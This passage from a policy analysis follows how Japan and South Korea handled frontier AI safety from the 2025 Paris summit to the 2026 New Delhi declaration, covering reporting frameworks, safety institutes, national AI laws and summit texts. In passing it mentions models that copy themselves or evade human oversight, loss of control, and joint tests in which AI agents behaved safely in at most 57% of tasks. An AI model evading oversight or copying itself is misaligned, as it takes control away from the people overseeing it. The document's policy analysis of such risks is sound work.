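Takaichi Sanae, a former economic security minister, also contributed a statement to a conference that the Boston Global Forum, a private organisation, linked to the summit. In *Statement from Former Japanese Minister of Economic Security Sanae Takaichi*, Takaichi (2025) wrote that "AI and security are inseparable." She promoted using AI to provide public services around the clock, and warned of cyberattacks on government AI systems and the manipulation of their data. She held no ministerial post in February and was not speaking for Japan, though she became prime minister that October.

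The communications ministry seems to have made little mention of Paris in its later briefings. In March 2025 it produced three slides on the Hiroshima AI Process and related international developments, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025). All three are about the Friends Group and its new circle of partner organisations, and none mentions the summit. Three slides have to leave out a lot, but the ministry's choice shows the same preference for Hiroshima as the safety institute's account of its own origins.

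### What the reporting framework asks of developers

The reporting framework was meant to fix a weakness in the Hiroshima code of conduct. Developers could endorse the code without showing that they did anything differently. G7 ministers agreed in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to develop a way to monitor how developers apply it, according to the communications ministry's *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025). The G7 ran a trial, and its members settled the basic operating rules that December. Adachi described the framework as a way to check how far developers that have chosen to follow the code are carrying it out. Developers take part voluntarily and report publicly on their own conduct.

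The framework covers severe risks through the code's first action, which addresses weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. A company that reports fully on how it applies the code should therefore explain what it does about these risks. Suppose one developer reports that, before release, outside biologists tried to get its model to help them with a pathogen, while a competitor writes two vague sentences about responsible testing. Customers, journalists and governments can compare the two reports and ask the competitor why it disclosed so little. This puts useful pressure on companies without requiring a new law.

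The limits also come from the code, which sets no thresholds and, unlike the Seoul commitments, has no provision for holding back a model that is too dangerous. A developer that found a dangerous capability, added a few safeguards and released the model could still file a good report by describing all of this accurately, even if the release was a bad decision.

Another problem is that the code covers so much besides severe risks that a company can write a long and respectable report with little on weapons. How much the framework improves frontier safety depends on whether governments and other readers press companies for detail on the first action.

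The framework was more useful to Japan than the Seoul commitments because no Japanese company had made those commitments, and Tokyo needed another way to get its own developers to explain their practices. Seven Japanese companies, including NTT, NEC and SoftBank, were among the 16 organisations that joined the partners' circle in late February, alongside Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The circle is meant partly to get developers to take part in the framework, but members have no obligations and don't have to file a report.

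### Why they signed when Washington did not

The Korean and Japanese accounts of the summit contain no explicit reason for signing the Paris statement after the United States had refused, and no complaint about what the statement leaves out.

The closest thing to a Korean explanation for signing is in The Asia Business Daily's report, which followed an announcement by Yoo's ministry. It presents the statement as a set of concrete plans based on the Seoul summit's values of safety, innovation and inclusion. If the ministry saw the statement that way, signing it simply meant upholding the values of its own summit. But the plans the newspaper lists are the public-interest platform, the energy observatory and the network studying AI's effects on jobs, none of which concerns severe risks.

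The newspaper also says that the United States and Britain refused to sign because they saw the statement as regulatory. This roughly fits the American position, but Koreans who relied on the report would not have learned that Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had publicly complained that the text did not address national security well enough. Yoo's officials may or may not have known about the complaint, but they had every opportunity to find out.

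Japan's reasons for signing have to be inferred. The statement named the Hiroshima AI Process among the international work it built on. Japan had gone to Paris to promote that process, so it would have been odd to reject a text that recognised it. The statement was also non-binding, which was compatible with Japan's own AI policy. Ichikawa (2025), writing for CSIS, describes that policy as an agile "soft-law approach", meaning one that relies on guidance more than binding rules, and adds that it aims to promote innovation and make different countries' governance systems work together.

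Japan also had to consider its alliance with the United States. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru had met President Trump in Washington on 7 February, four days before the summit ended, and presumably wanted to preserve the goodwill. Japan signed anyway, which suggests that his government did not expect the Americans to mind very much. Japan has not distanced itself from the French agenda since. In a joint statement in April 2026, *人工知能（AI）分野における協力に関する日仏共同声明*, the leaders of Japan and France wrote of developing AI that is internationally accessible and sustainable as well as safe, secure and trustworthy.

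### The Chinese ambassador and DeepSeek

Two days after the summit, South Korea's signature came up in an unrelated dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released an AI model in January that attracted worldwide attention, and South Korean government agencies were blocking access to it because they feared it would leak personal and confidential data. The country's intelligence service had sent a notice urging the government to take precautions.

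On 13 February the Chinese ambassador, Dai Bing, made his first public comment on the restrictions, according to Lokmat Times' *Chinese envoy cites South Korea's AI Action Summit action amid DeepSeek row* (2025). He wrote on X that China and South Korea had both signed the Paris statement, which he said reflected a shared commitment to the safe, sustainable and fair development of AI. He added that China would work with South Korea and others towards a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development". He implied, without saying so directly, that South Korea had broken its word.

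Dai's argument was weak as a reading of the statement, which is not binding and does not require a government to let its officials use any particular model. The statement also calls for AI that is secure and trustworthy, and South Korea could have quoted that in reply, since the worry about DeepSeek was that it was neither. Dai could make the argument because the statement is so general. A text that named particular dangers, or described how governments should test a model before trusting it, would have been harder to use to defend a product that a signatory had blocked over data security.

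The episode shows that signing had a small diplomatic downside for South Korea, in its relations with China rather than the United States. The dispute has little bearing on frontier safety, because the Korean agencies were worried about where their data went, which would also have been a problem with a much less capable model.

### How much weight the network bid and the framework can bear

Yoo's speech about power consumption seems inconsistent with his bid to lead the safety institutes, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about venues may reconcile them. If large summits are bad places to discuss severe risks, a sensible government might talk about chips on stage and do its safety work in a small technical body like the network of institutes. On that reading, the bid is strong evidence of the government's interest in safety, and the speech is little evidence against it.

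The case depends entirely on the bid, which was only announced. The speech took place, but the bid does not appear in the account of Yoo's meetings, and the announcement came with no reported offer of money, staff or tests. The bid is still the clearest sign from either country, in the days around the summit, that it wanted to keep the safety institutes working together. A proposal that a minister publicises before making it deserves more credit than a phrase in a speech, but much less than a joint test that institutes have run.

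Adachi's planned message for Paris was the reporting framework itself, so Japan had no such gap to explain. The framework was also more solid than the Korean bid, because the G7 had spent most of a year preparing it and it gave developers something specific to do. But Adachi's case for it was about spreading the Hiroshima process to more countries and companies. He did not mention the dangerous capabilities in the code's first action, so Japan's promotion of the framework did not amount to pressing developers on them. The framework itself deserves partial credit, since a conscientious developer would have to address those capabilities in its report.

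Either project could have continued the work on thresholds that the Paris statement dropped. The safety institutes could have drafted the proposals that ministers had wanted, separately from the summit and its hosts. The reporting framework could have included a question about the level of risk at which each developer would stop. That question would have gone beyond the code of conduct, which Japan was persuading other countries to support as it stood.

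## The year between the summits, February 2025 to February 2026

Japan hosted and chaired the first in-person meeting of the Friends Group in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, sixteen days after the Paris summit. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The meeting gave Japan another chance to ask more of AI developers.

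Prime Minister Ishiba sent a video message about cooperation on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Officials presented their national policies, and speakers introduced the new reporting framework. The ministry wanted to win support beyond the G7 and to train officials from developing countries. Participants discussed risks as well as opportunities, but the ministry's summary, *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, does not mention dangerous capabilities or thresholds.

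The Hiroshima process's Friends Group had grown from 49 members at its launch to 59 by November 2025, and 24 organisations had filed reports under the framework, the ministry told an advisory panel in December. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and nine Japanese companies. The only Korean participant was a school, Fayston Preparatory, although South Korea belongs to the Friends Group and Naver and Samsung had made the Seoul commitments. Participants must answer every question and report again each year. But one of the first questions is how the organisation itself defines or classifies AI risks, so a developer can answer in full without discussing weapons.

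South Korea's foreign ministry also opened a temporary AI Diplomacy Division that week, on 25 February. The ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Launches AI Diplomacy Division* (2025) lists the division's tasks as building partnerships with countries such as the United States and representing South Korea in the UN, the G7 and G20, the OECD and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. The ministry recalled the Seoul summit with pride but did not list the network of safety institutes among the forums where the division would work.

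### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. In its outline of the bill, the government worried that Japan was falling behind in AI and that the public distrusted the technology. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China, and private investment in AI was about a hundredth of the American figure. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the US, Germany or China.

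The law deals mainly with the first worry. Its declared aim is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. It creates a headquarters of all government ministers, led by the prime minister, and requires the government to write a national AI plan. Officials must also issue guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and advise the businesses involved. Companies must cooperate, but the law sets no penalties for those that do not, and no special duties for developers of frontier models.

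In February 2024 a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. According to Ichikawa, who studies innovation policy at Hitotsubashi University, the party was less concerned with reducing risks in Japan than with avoiding criticism for weak legislation if advanced AI caused trouble elsewhere. That motive would help explain why the duties disappeared once the United States lost interest in regulation.

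Ichikawa also attributes the light approach partly to culture, saying the Japanese public does not share the Western fear that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. That may be true, but it does not explain why the government passed a law without penalties when three-quarters of the public wanted regulation. People can want rules about fraud or privacy without worrying about extinction, and the law is not strict about those either.

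When the new headquarters first met, on 12 September, one minister, Murakami Seiichiro of internal affairs, noted warnings that humans could lose control of AI and said he wanted specialists to study Japan's strategy in depth. Ishiba then gave the plan four themes: using AI, building it, making it more trustworthy, and working alongside it. According to the minutes, he mentioned misuse that violates people's rights when he spoke about trustworthiness, but did not take up Murakami's point.

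### The safety institutes test agents and lose a word

The most technical safety work of the year took place in the international network of safety institutes. On 11 February, the day the Paris summit ended, Singapore and Japan announced a report on a joint test of language models (Digital Policy Alert, *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*, 2025). It was the network's second joint test. According to Korea AISI, the Korean safety institute, the test covered ten languages and included two sets of hacking tasks and a Japanese set of questions that a model should handle with care.

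The third exercise, published in July, was the largest. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and Britain led the other part, on cyberattacks. Japan and South Korea translated the fraud and leak tasks into their own languages and checked the results by hand. South Korea also varied the models and settings, and helped analyse the records of the hacking attempts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list Japan among the contributors to the cyber part. Japan's role was probably more to coordinate, since Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names it as one of three leaders of the whole exercise. The United States, which had helped lead the first test, is not among the participants.

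As agents, the better of the two models behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. In an earlier exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the best scores were around 99%. The institutes also tried using other AI models to grade the agents, which would make testing much cheaper, but these graders disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time and were usually too lenient. The institutes cautioned that the tests were small and differed in content, and that they were mainly studying how to test, not how dangerous the models were.

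This work is useful groundwork for common thresholds, but fraud and leaked customer records are not the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul. The hacking tasks come closer, but none of the three exercises covered biological weapons or models that escape human oversight. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a further test that South Korea's institute ran with Singapore, again on whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work.

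In July the institute directors also argued about the network's name. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both wanted to drop "safety" from the network's name too. Japan, South Korea and Singapore objected, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025). In an interview with Choonsik Yoo, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025), the head of the Korean institute confirmed that opposition from some members had blocked the change. At the same meeting the members chose Ilott, the British director, as their next chair. The leadership would therefore pass from the United States to Britain, although MLex had reported in February that South Korea planned to seek it.

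The objection only delayed the change. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When the network began a year earlier, all ten members backed a mission statement that gave its purpose as starting a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. Its members now spoke of measuring what advanced AI can do, and of public trust as a condition for adoption.

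The new name may not make the work worse, because thresholds depend on measuring capabilities. But a network for measurement, unlike one for safety, doesn't have to explain what danger it is studying, so it can choose to measure almost anything, including how well a chatbot speaks Korean. Japan and South Korea supported the old purpose in July. They gave up little by objecting, but they did so against their main ally, and both kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

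### A new president, an Indian partnership and two speeches

South Korea elected a new president, Lee Jae-myung, in June 2025. His government's AI strategy focused on growth. *Korea's National AI Strategy*, a set of slides by Kim, the science attaché at the South Korean embassy in Washington, gives the goal as becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. The twelve items under that goal include 50,000 government-backed AI processors, Korean general-purpose models, and the reform of regulations that hold AI back. The government also planned to promote Korean ideas about AI at the UN and APEC. None of the twelve items is about severe risks, though the slides list hosting the Seoul summit among South Korea's strengths. As a diplomat's summary, the slides simplify the policy, but they show what the government wanted Americans to notice.

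Meanwhile, Japan was building a partnership with India, the host of the next summit. Ishiba and Prime Minister Modi launched the Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative in August 2025, and their joint statement also mentioned an invitation for Ishiba to attend the New Delhi summit. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative* (2026) gives the motives as economic security and helping Japanese companies expand into a fast-growing market. The projects include data centres in Maharashtra, a data platform for transport in Delhi, exchanges of researchers, and work on large language models. Governance is one of four areas of cooperation, and consists of promoting GPAI and international rules such as the Hiroshima process. The two governments did not include joint testing of models, although India's AI programme has a strand on safe and trusted AI that could have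 been a starting point.

In September both countries spoke about AI at the UN, on consecutive days, and their speeches differed sharply. Lee chaired a Security Council debate on the 24th. He compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour us, an image he took from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He said that if AI did lead to human extinction, "as many experts warn", it would probably be because countries had failed to agree on common norms. He also warned of terrorism and cyberattacks if the technology got out of control. The full text is in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*.

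Akahori Takeshi, a senior deputy foreign minister, spoke for Japan the next day at the launch of the UN's dialogue on AI governance. The risks he named were widening inequality and misinformation. He presented the Hiroshima process and Japan's support for training 30,000 AI professionals in Africa, according to his *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs* (2025). This emphasis is understandable because his audience was there to discuss inclusive governance, but Lee's audience also had many other concerns, and he still mentioned extinction.

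Lee's speech would easily meet the standard for a summit speech, but his remedies were much vaguer than the rest of it. He called for "responsible use" and "AI for all", and recalled the Seoul Declaration's three goals without mentioning thresholds or the companies' commitments. As the next project, he offered an AI initiative for APEC, which South Korea was chairing.

### Gyeongju and the American deals

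APEC's 21 members approved that initiative at their summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November. South Korea had proposed it, as MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* (2025) reported, so it is a good indication of how the new government used its role as host. The leaders agreed to promote AI innovation, train workers and officials, and encourage investment in data centres and energy. South Korea promised to pay for and run an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which would provide training and share information.

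The text that APEC (2025) published does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The leaders call for AI that is secure, reliable and trustworthy, omitting "safe" from the usual phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Five weeks earlier, Lee had told the Security Council that he was working on this initiative so that AI could contribute to prosperity, and the text focuses on that aim.

South Korea was limited in what it could write because APEC is an economic forum that works by consensus, and its members include the United States and China. At the Security Council debate, the American representative had called "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress and rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. A passage on losing control of AI would probably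 not have won consensus, but a sentence on testing advanced models might have, since the US was still testing them itself. There is no sign that South Korea tried to include one.

Both countries also signed technology agreements with the United States in the last week of October. McKenzie (2025) noted that the agreements are not legally binding. The agreement with Japan promotes joint AI exports and what Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) called "pro-innovation" policy frameworks. It also refocuses the partnership between the Japanese and US institutes on measurement science and standards, according to MeriTalk's *US Signs Tech Prosperity Deals With Japan, South Korea*. The international network made the same shift six weeks later.

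### Takaichi's instructions

Takaichi Sanae, who had replaced Ishiba as prime minister in October, took more interest in the safety institute than he had. On 29 October she met Dario Amodei of Anthropic. That day the company and the institute signed an agreement to share information on evaluating models and to develop tools for assessing capabilities and risks. Takaichi thanked Amodei for cooperating on safety and hoped Anthropic would invest more in Japan.

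On 19 December, at a ten-minute meeting of the AI headquarters, Takaichi ordered ministers to expand the institute to 200 people, about the size of the British one, because anxiety about AI safety was growing. She also told them to work towards hosting an AI summit in Japan as soon as possible, to create "trustworthy AI" together with the world. The other instructions in the minutes were about adoption and industry, such as giving more than 100,000 officials access to a government AI system and investing over a trillion yen in AI measures. Jiji Press reported that the summit would discuss the risks of AI among other issues (*Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*).

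The ruling party published a more specific proposal the same day. The party wanted developers around the world to commission the Japanese institute to evaluate frontier models before release, and wanted the institute to get better at assessing AI-driven cyberattacks. The proposal set an initial target of 60 staff. It was closer to the testing that governments had discussed at Bletchley than anything else Japan produced that year.

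The institute was not yet able to do this. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, the Cabinet Office paper *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* reported that the institute had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies, and had mostly published guides for companies. It could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models on its own, and it did not check models for hidden backdoors. The government had allocated 8.8 billion yen to strengthen it, compared with 380 million yen in the previous year's supplementary budget. The money was for testing equipment, work on Japanese-language output, robots and AI agents, and research into assessing frontier models in advance. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer it on 30 January 2026, so Japan would have few results from the funding by the New Delhi summit.

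Japan's plan to host a summit was less about safety. The Cabinet Office expected hosting to raise Japan's standing, spread the Hiroshima process, attract foreign companies and investors, and encourage the Japanese to use AI. Switzerland had already announced a summit for 2027, so Japan was aiming for 2028 or later, and officials intended to find out in New Delhi which other countries wanted to host.

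The same paper establishes that Matsumoto, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, represented Japan in Paris. Among the G7 countries, the EU, India, South Korea and China, only Japan sent no one of ministerial rank to Paris, and it had not sent a minister to Bletchley or Seoul in person either. Judging by the rank of its representatives, Japan had treated the whole series as a minor event, including when the subject was frontier safety. It became more interested in the summits when the idea of hosting one arose.

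At the December meeting, Foreign Minister Motegi Toshimitsu said he would use the New Delhi summit and a second Friends Group meeting in March to expand the Hiroshima process. He also wanted to build an ecosystem of safe, secure and trustworthy AI with India, Southeast Asia and the rest of the Global South. He did not mention the institute or pre-release testing. Matsumoto Hisashi, the minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, raised attacks that use AI, but as a matter for Japan's own ministries.

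### South Korea's duty for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, four weeks before the New Delhi summit. Most of it promotes the AI industry or regulates ordinary uses, for example by requiring labels on deepfakes and human supervision of "high-impact" systems in fields such as energy and transport. It also gives the country's safety institute a legal basis. Article 32 covers frontier models. A company whose system passes a certain size must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

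The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. This is the total number of calculations used to train the model. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes it as a speed. Legislators like this measure because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes rougher as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

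Officials called the duty a world first, but the EU had applied similar duties to models above a tenth of that size since August 2025. More importantly, when the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for the duty, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The government had also promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year. After that, a company that ignored an order to correct a violation could be fined at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a developer of frontier models.

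The South Korean government did resist some pressure to weaken the law further. In December the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties altogether and kept its draft decree largely as it was, as Choonsik Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The ministry can lower the threshold by decree, so a duty that covers no model today can cover one later without a new vote in parliament. Japan's law gives its government no such power, although it has a review clause, which the government began to use in 2026.

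### Had the subject moved or shrunk?

One hopeful reading of this year is that governments stopped making speeches about catastrophe because they had handed the problem to people who could work on it. Parts of the record fit this reading. South Korea turned a concern from its own summit into a legal duty. Japan raised its institute's funding to more than twenty times the earlier amount, and both countries helped test AI agents in an exercise that the United States had dropped out of.

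The work moved away from much of its original subject. At Seoul, ministers had wanted thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Article 32 instead sets a threshold for how much computing went into a model. This threshold determines which companies must look for risks, but not what they must do if they find that a model is too dangerous to release. The institutes could have filled this gap, but they spent the year on how to test for fraud, data leaks and hacking.

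Cyberattacks are the exception. The joint tests, the Japanese ruling party's proposal and the Cabinet Office's plans for the institute all covered them, and officials could point to real cases, including a Chinese group that had used Anthropic's Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign. Loss of control received much less attention. The Cabinet Office noted that the British and Canadian institutes had started a fund, worth about 3 billion yen, for research on keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions, but its own plans for the 8.8 billion yen included nothing comparable. South Korea's president had spoken about losing control more bluntly than almost any other leader, but the AI text from the summit he later chaired did not contain the word "risk".

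Frontier safety had partly moved into law and technical work, where it was narrowed to the dangers officials could already see. Both governments still had the means to raise the other dangers. South Korea could have asked other countries in New Delhi to adopt a duty like Article 32, and Japan could have offered its new funding for joint tests of capabilities the network had not yet examined.

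## The New Delhi declaration and the companies' frontier commitments

Japan, South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which the Indian government released on 21 February 2026. Like the earlier summit texts, it is not binding. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China and Russia also endorsed it.

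Press counts differ because countries kept joining. The Indian government counted 88 endorsers on the day of release, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). One more endorser joined later. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) gives a figure of 86 countries, which fits the initial 88 minus the EU and IFAD.

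The government delayed the release by a day to collect more names, but it had settled the wording well before then. The revised draft that EU member states received on 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text except for spelling and minor grammar. Japan and South Korea presumably saw the same draft, so they would have had more than a week to object.

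### The seven pillars

The declaration has a preamble, seven short sections that the hosts called pillars or "chakras", and a conclusion. In most pillars, governments agree that something is important and then mention a voluntary project that a summit working group had prepared.

In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly use two verbs, "recognize" and "take note of", six times each. "Take note of" is as weak as "note" was in the Paris statement. The UN General Assembly, whose usage diplomats tend to follow, has formally declared that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A government can therefore take note of a set of principles and later ignore them without contradicting itself.

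Neither verb amounts to a promise, but "recognize" goes further because it means accepting that a claim is true or that something matters. How much further depends on the words that follow. A government that recognizes "the importance of" security accepts that security matters, but one that recognizes "the development of" a platform accepts only that someone is building it.

In the first pillar, on democratizing AI resources, governments recognize the importance of making these resources affordable and take note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to them. Only 25 countries and international organizations endorsed the charter, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Most of the governments that took note of the charter were evidently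 not ready to support it.

Under the pillar on economic growth and social good, governments only take note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked in one country and that others might copy. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that its developers are now piloting in African countries with similar legal systems. Governments also only take note of initiatives under three other pillars: a network of research institutions under science, a platform for exchanging knowledge under access for social empowerment, and, under human capital, principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.

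The pillar on resilience, innovation and efficiency is mainly about energy. Governments recognize that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient AI systems. These principles, which concern electricity and costs, get stronger support than any other project in the declaration.

### Secure and Trusted AI

The remaining pillar, "Secure and Trusted AI", is the only one that deals with the dangers of AI, and it is three sentences long. In the first, governments describe "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the foundation for public trust and economic benefits. The usual phrase also includes "safe", which was missing from the APEC text a few months earlier too. "Robust" usually describes a system that keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it.

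In the second sentence, which contains most of the substance, governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without explaining whose security they mean or what threatens it. "Security aspects" could cover a hostile state stealing a model, criminals using one to break into banks, or a chatbot leaking customers' data.

They then recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. Companies and engineers can supply the first three. Governments are responsible for the policy frameworks, but almost any government could cite laws it already has.

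The Seoul commitments are an industry-led voluntary measure, so this wording could cover them. But in Seoul, governments had also wanted a role of their own, working out common thresholds for severe risk. In New Delhi, they left the lead to industry and did not mention thresholds.

In the New Delhi declaration, governments recognize the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can use and adapt. The Commons comes with a voluntary guidance note. A working group co-chaired by Japan and Brazil prepared the Commons, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*.

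That group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", not "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues call the group's proposal an "AI Safety Commons", and CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, the programme of a related event at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists a closed discussion under the same name. If this is the same project, as seems likely, someone removed "safe" or "safety" from the names of both the pillar and its main product before governments endorsed them. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes and may have wanted it removed here too, but that is a guess.

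The working group's other task also seems to have shrunk. Before the summit, Transformer reported that the group would produce a "global governance framework for AI". IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, instead includes a "Guidance Note on AI Governance", which sounds much more modest and much easier for Washington to accept.

A health ministry, for example, could still use a test from the Commons to check whether a chatbot gives sound advice about tuberculosis in the local language. An open library is less suitable for testing severe risks, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains questions and answers that experts would not want to publish. Developers could also train their models on any public test, which would make good scores meaningless. The Commons may therefore spread ordinary testing skills widely and leave testing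 for the dangers that ministers named in Seoul to safety institutes and companies.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi compared

The declaration does not contain "frontier", "risk", "safe" or "safety" in any form, nor "threshold", "weapon" or "oversight". "Voluntary" appears ten times. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety across the summit series and found 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. Free Malaysia Today nonetheless described the New Delhi declaration as cautious about safety risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, though neither appears in the text.

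The Paris statement named the Hiroshima AI Process and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". Japan and South Korea therefore endorsed a text that mentions neither the Hiroshima process, Japan's main project in AI diplomacy, nor the Seoul summit, which South Korea had hosted.

The table uses the Seoul ministers' statement because governments went further on severe risks there than in the leaders' declaration the day before. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that, besides thresholds, the ministers planned to make their countries' frameworks for managing AI risks compatible.

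| | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| **Words on severe risk** | Help for "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons; models that "evade human oversight" | None; the only risks that governments promise to address are those to "information integrity" | None; governments mention "potential security aspects" |
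| **Duties named** | Identify thresholds for severe risks; make risk frameworks compatible | Keep addressing risks to information integrity; continue work on transparency | None on safety; a general promise to "foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity |
| **Follow-up work ordered** | An ambition to develop proposals on thresholds before the French summit | None on severe risks; plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel, a public-interest platform, and observatories on energy and work | None with a date; governments "look forward to continued cooperation" |

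Of the 27 countries in the Seoul column, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These 25 governments had written about biological weapons in 2024, but in New Delhi they had to agree on a text with dozens of others.

It was easy for them to drop the subject. The summit series still has only an improvised secretariat, as the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* points out. No official is therefore responsible for asking what happened to the thresholds, and a government that wanted to know would have to ask.

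### Why Washington and London could sign

American policy had not softened since Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit the day before the declaration came out. He could still accept the declaration because it does not contain the words "governance" or "regulation". It also omits any mention of the United Nations, multilateralism, sustainability, diversity or inclusion, which make up most of the language that reportedly put the Americans off in Paris. It does include a reference to respecting "national sovereignty".

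The declaration also had some appeal for the Trump administration. MeriTalk noted that its wording on security, voluntary measures and innovation fits the administration's positions. Wider adoption of AI also means more customers for American companies. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in New Delhi, Kratsios urged other countries to build their own AI capabilities on American technology.

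Washington signed a bilateral AI declaration with India the day before the summit text came out. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains to which Japan and South Korea already belonged. Washington therefore had little reason to snub India over a text that required nothing. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the US signature on the summit text as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

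Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaints in 2025 that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration has nothing on global governance and little on national security, since "security in AI systems" mostly means protecting the systems themselves. A British official could reply that security at least has its own pillar now, and that the declaration makes no governance proposals that could be unclear.

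Still, Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, refusing to sign in Paris and signing in New Delhi. This fits slightly better with the suspicion that Britain was following the United States than with the official explanation. Two summits are not enough to settle the matter, especially since both the host and the text changed.

### What 90 signatures can show

The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. Because the group is so mixed, a signature is even weaker evidence of a government's priorities than it was in Paris.

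Japan's endorsement of the declaration is probably weak evidence that it is worried about frontier AI. More than 100 countries sent delegations and 90 endorsed the text, which suggests that worried and indifferent governments endorsed it at similar rates. If, hypothetically, 90% of each group endorsed it, learning that Japan did so would not change the odds that Japan is worried.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Agence France-Presse that the declaration's wide support, and the American signature in particular, revealed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". She may be right about the text, but her argument does not apply to every government that endorsed it, since some may have wanted a stronger text and signed this one out of courtesy to India.

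Japan and South Korea did not refuse to endorse the declaration, so what they said and did around the summit is better evidence of their priorities.

### The companies' two promises

On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of two voluntary promises by companies. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* gives the details.

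Under the first commitment, the companies are to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The statistics are meant to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. For example, if they showed that accountants were handing over a large part of their work to AI, a ministry could change its training courses. Anthropic already published data of this kind, so the promise required little change from it.

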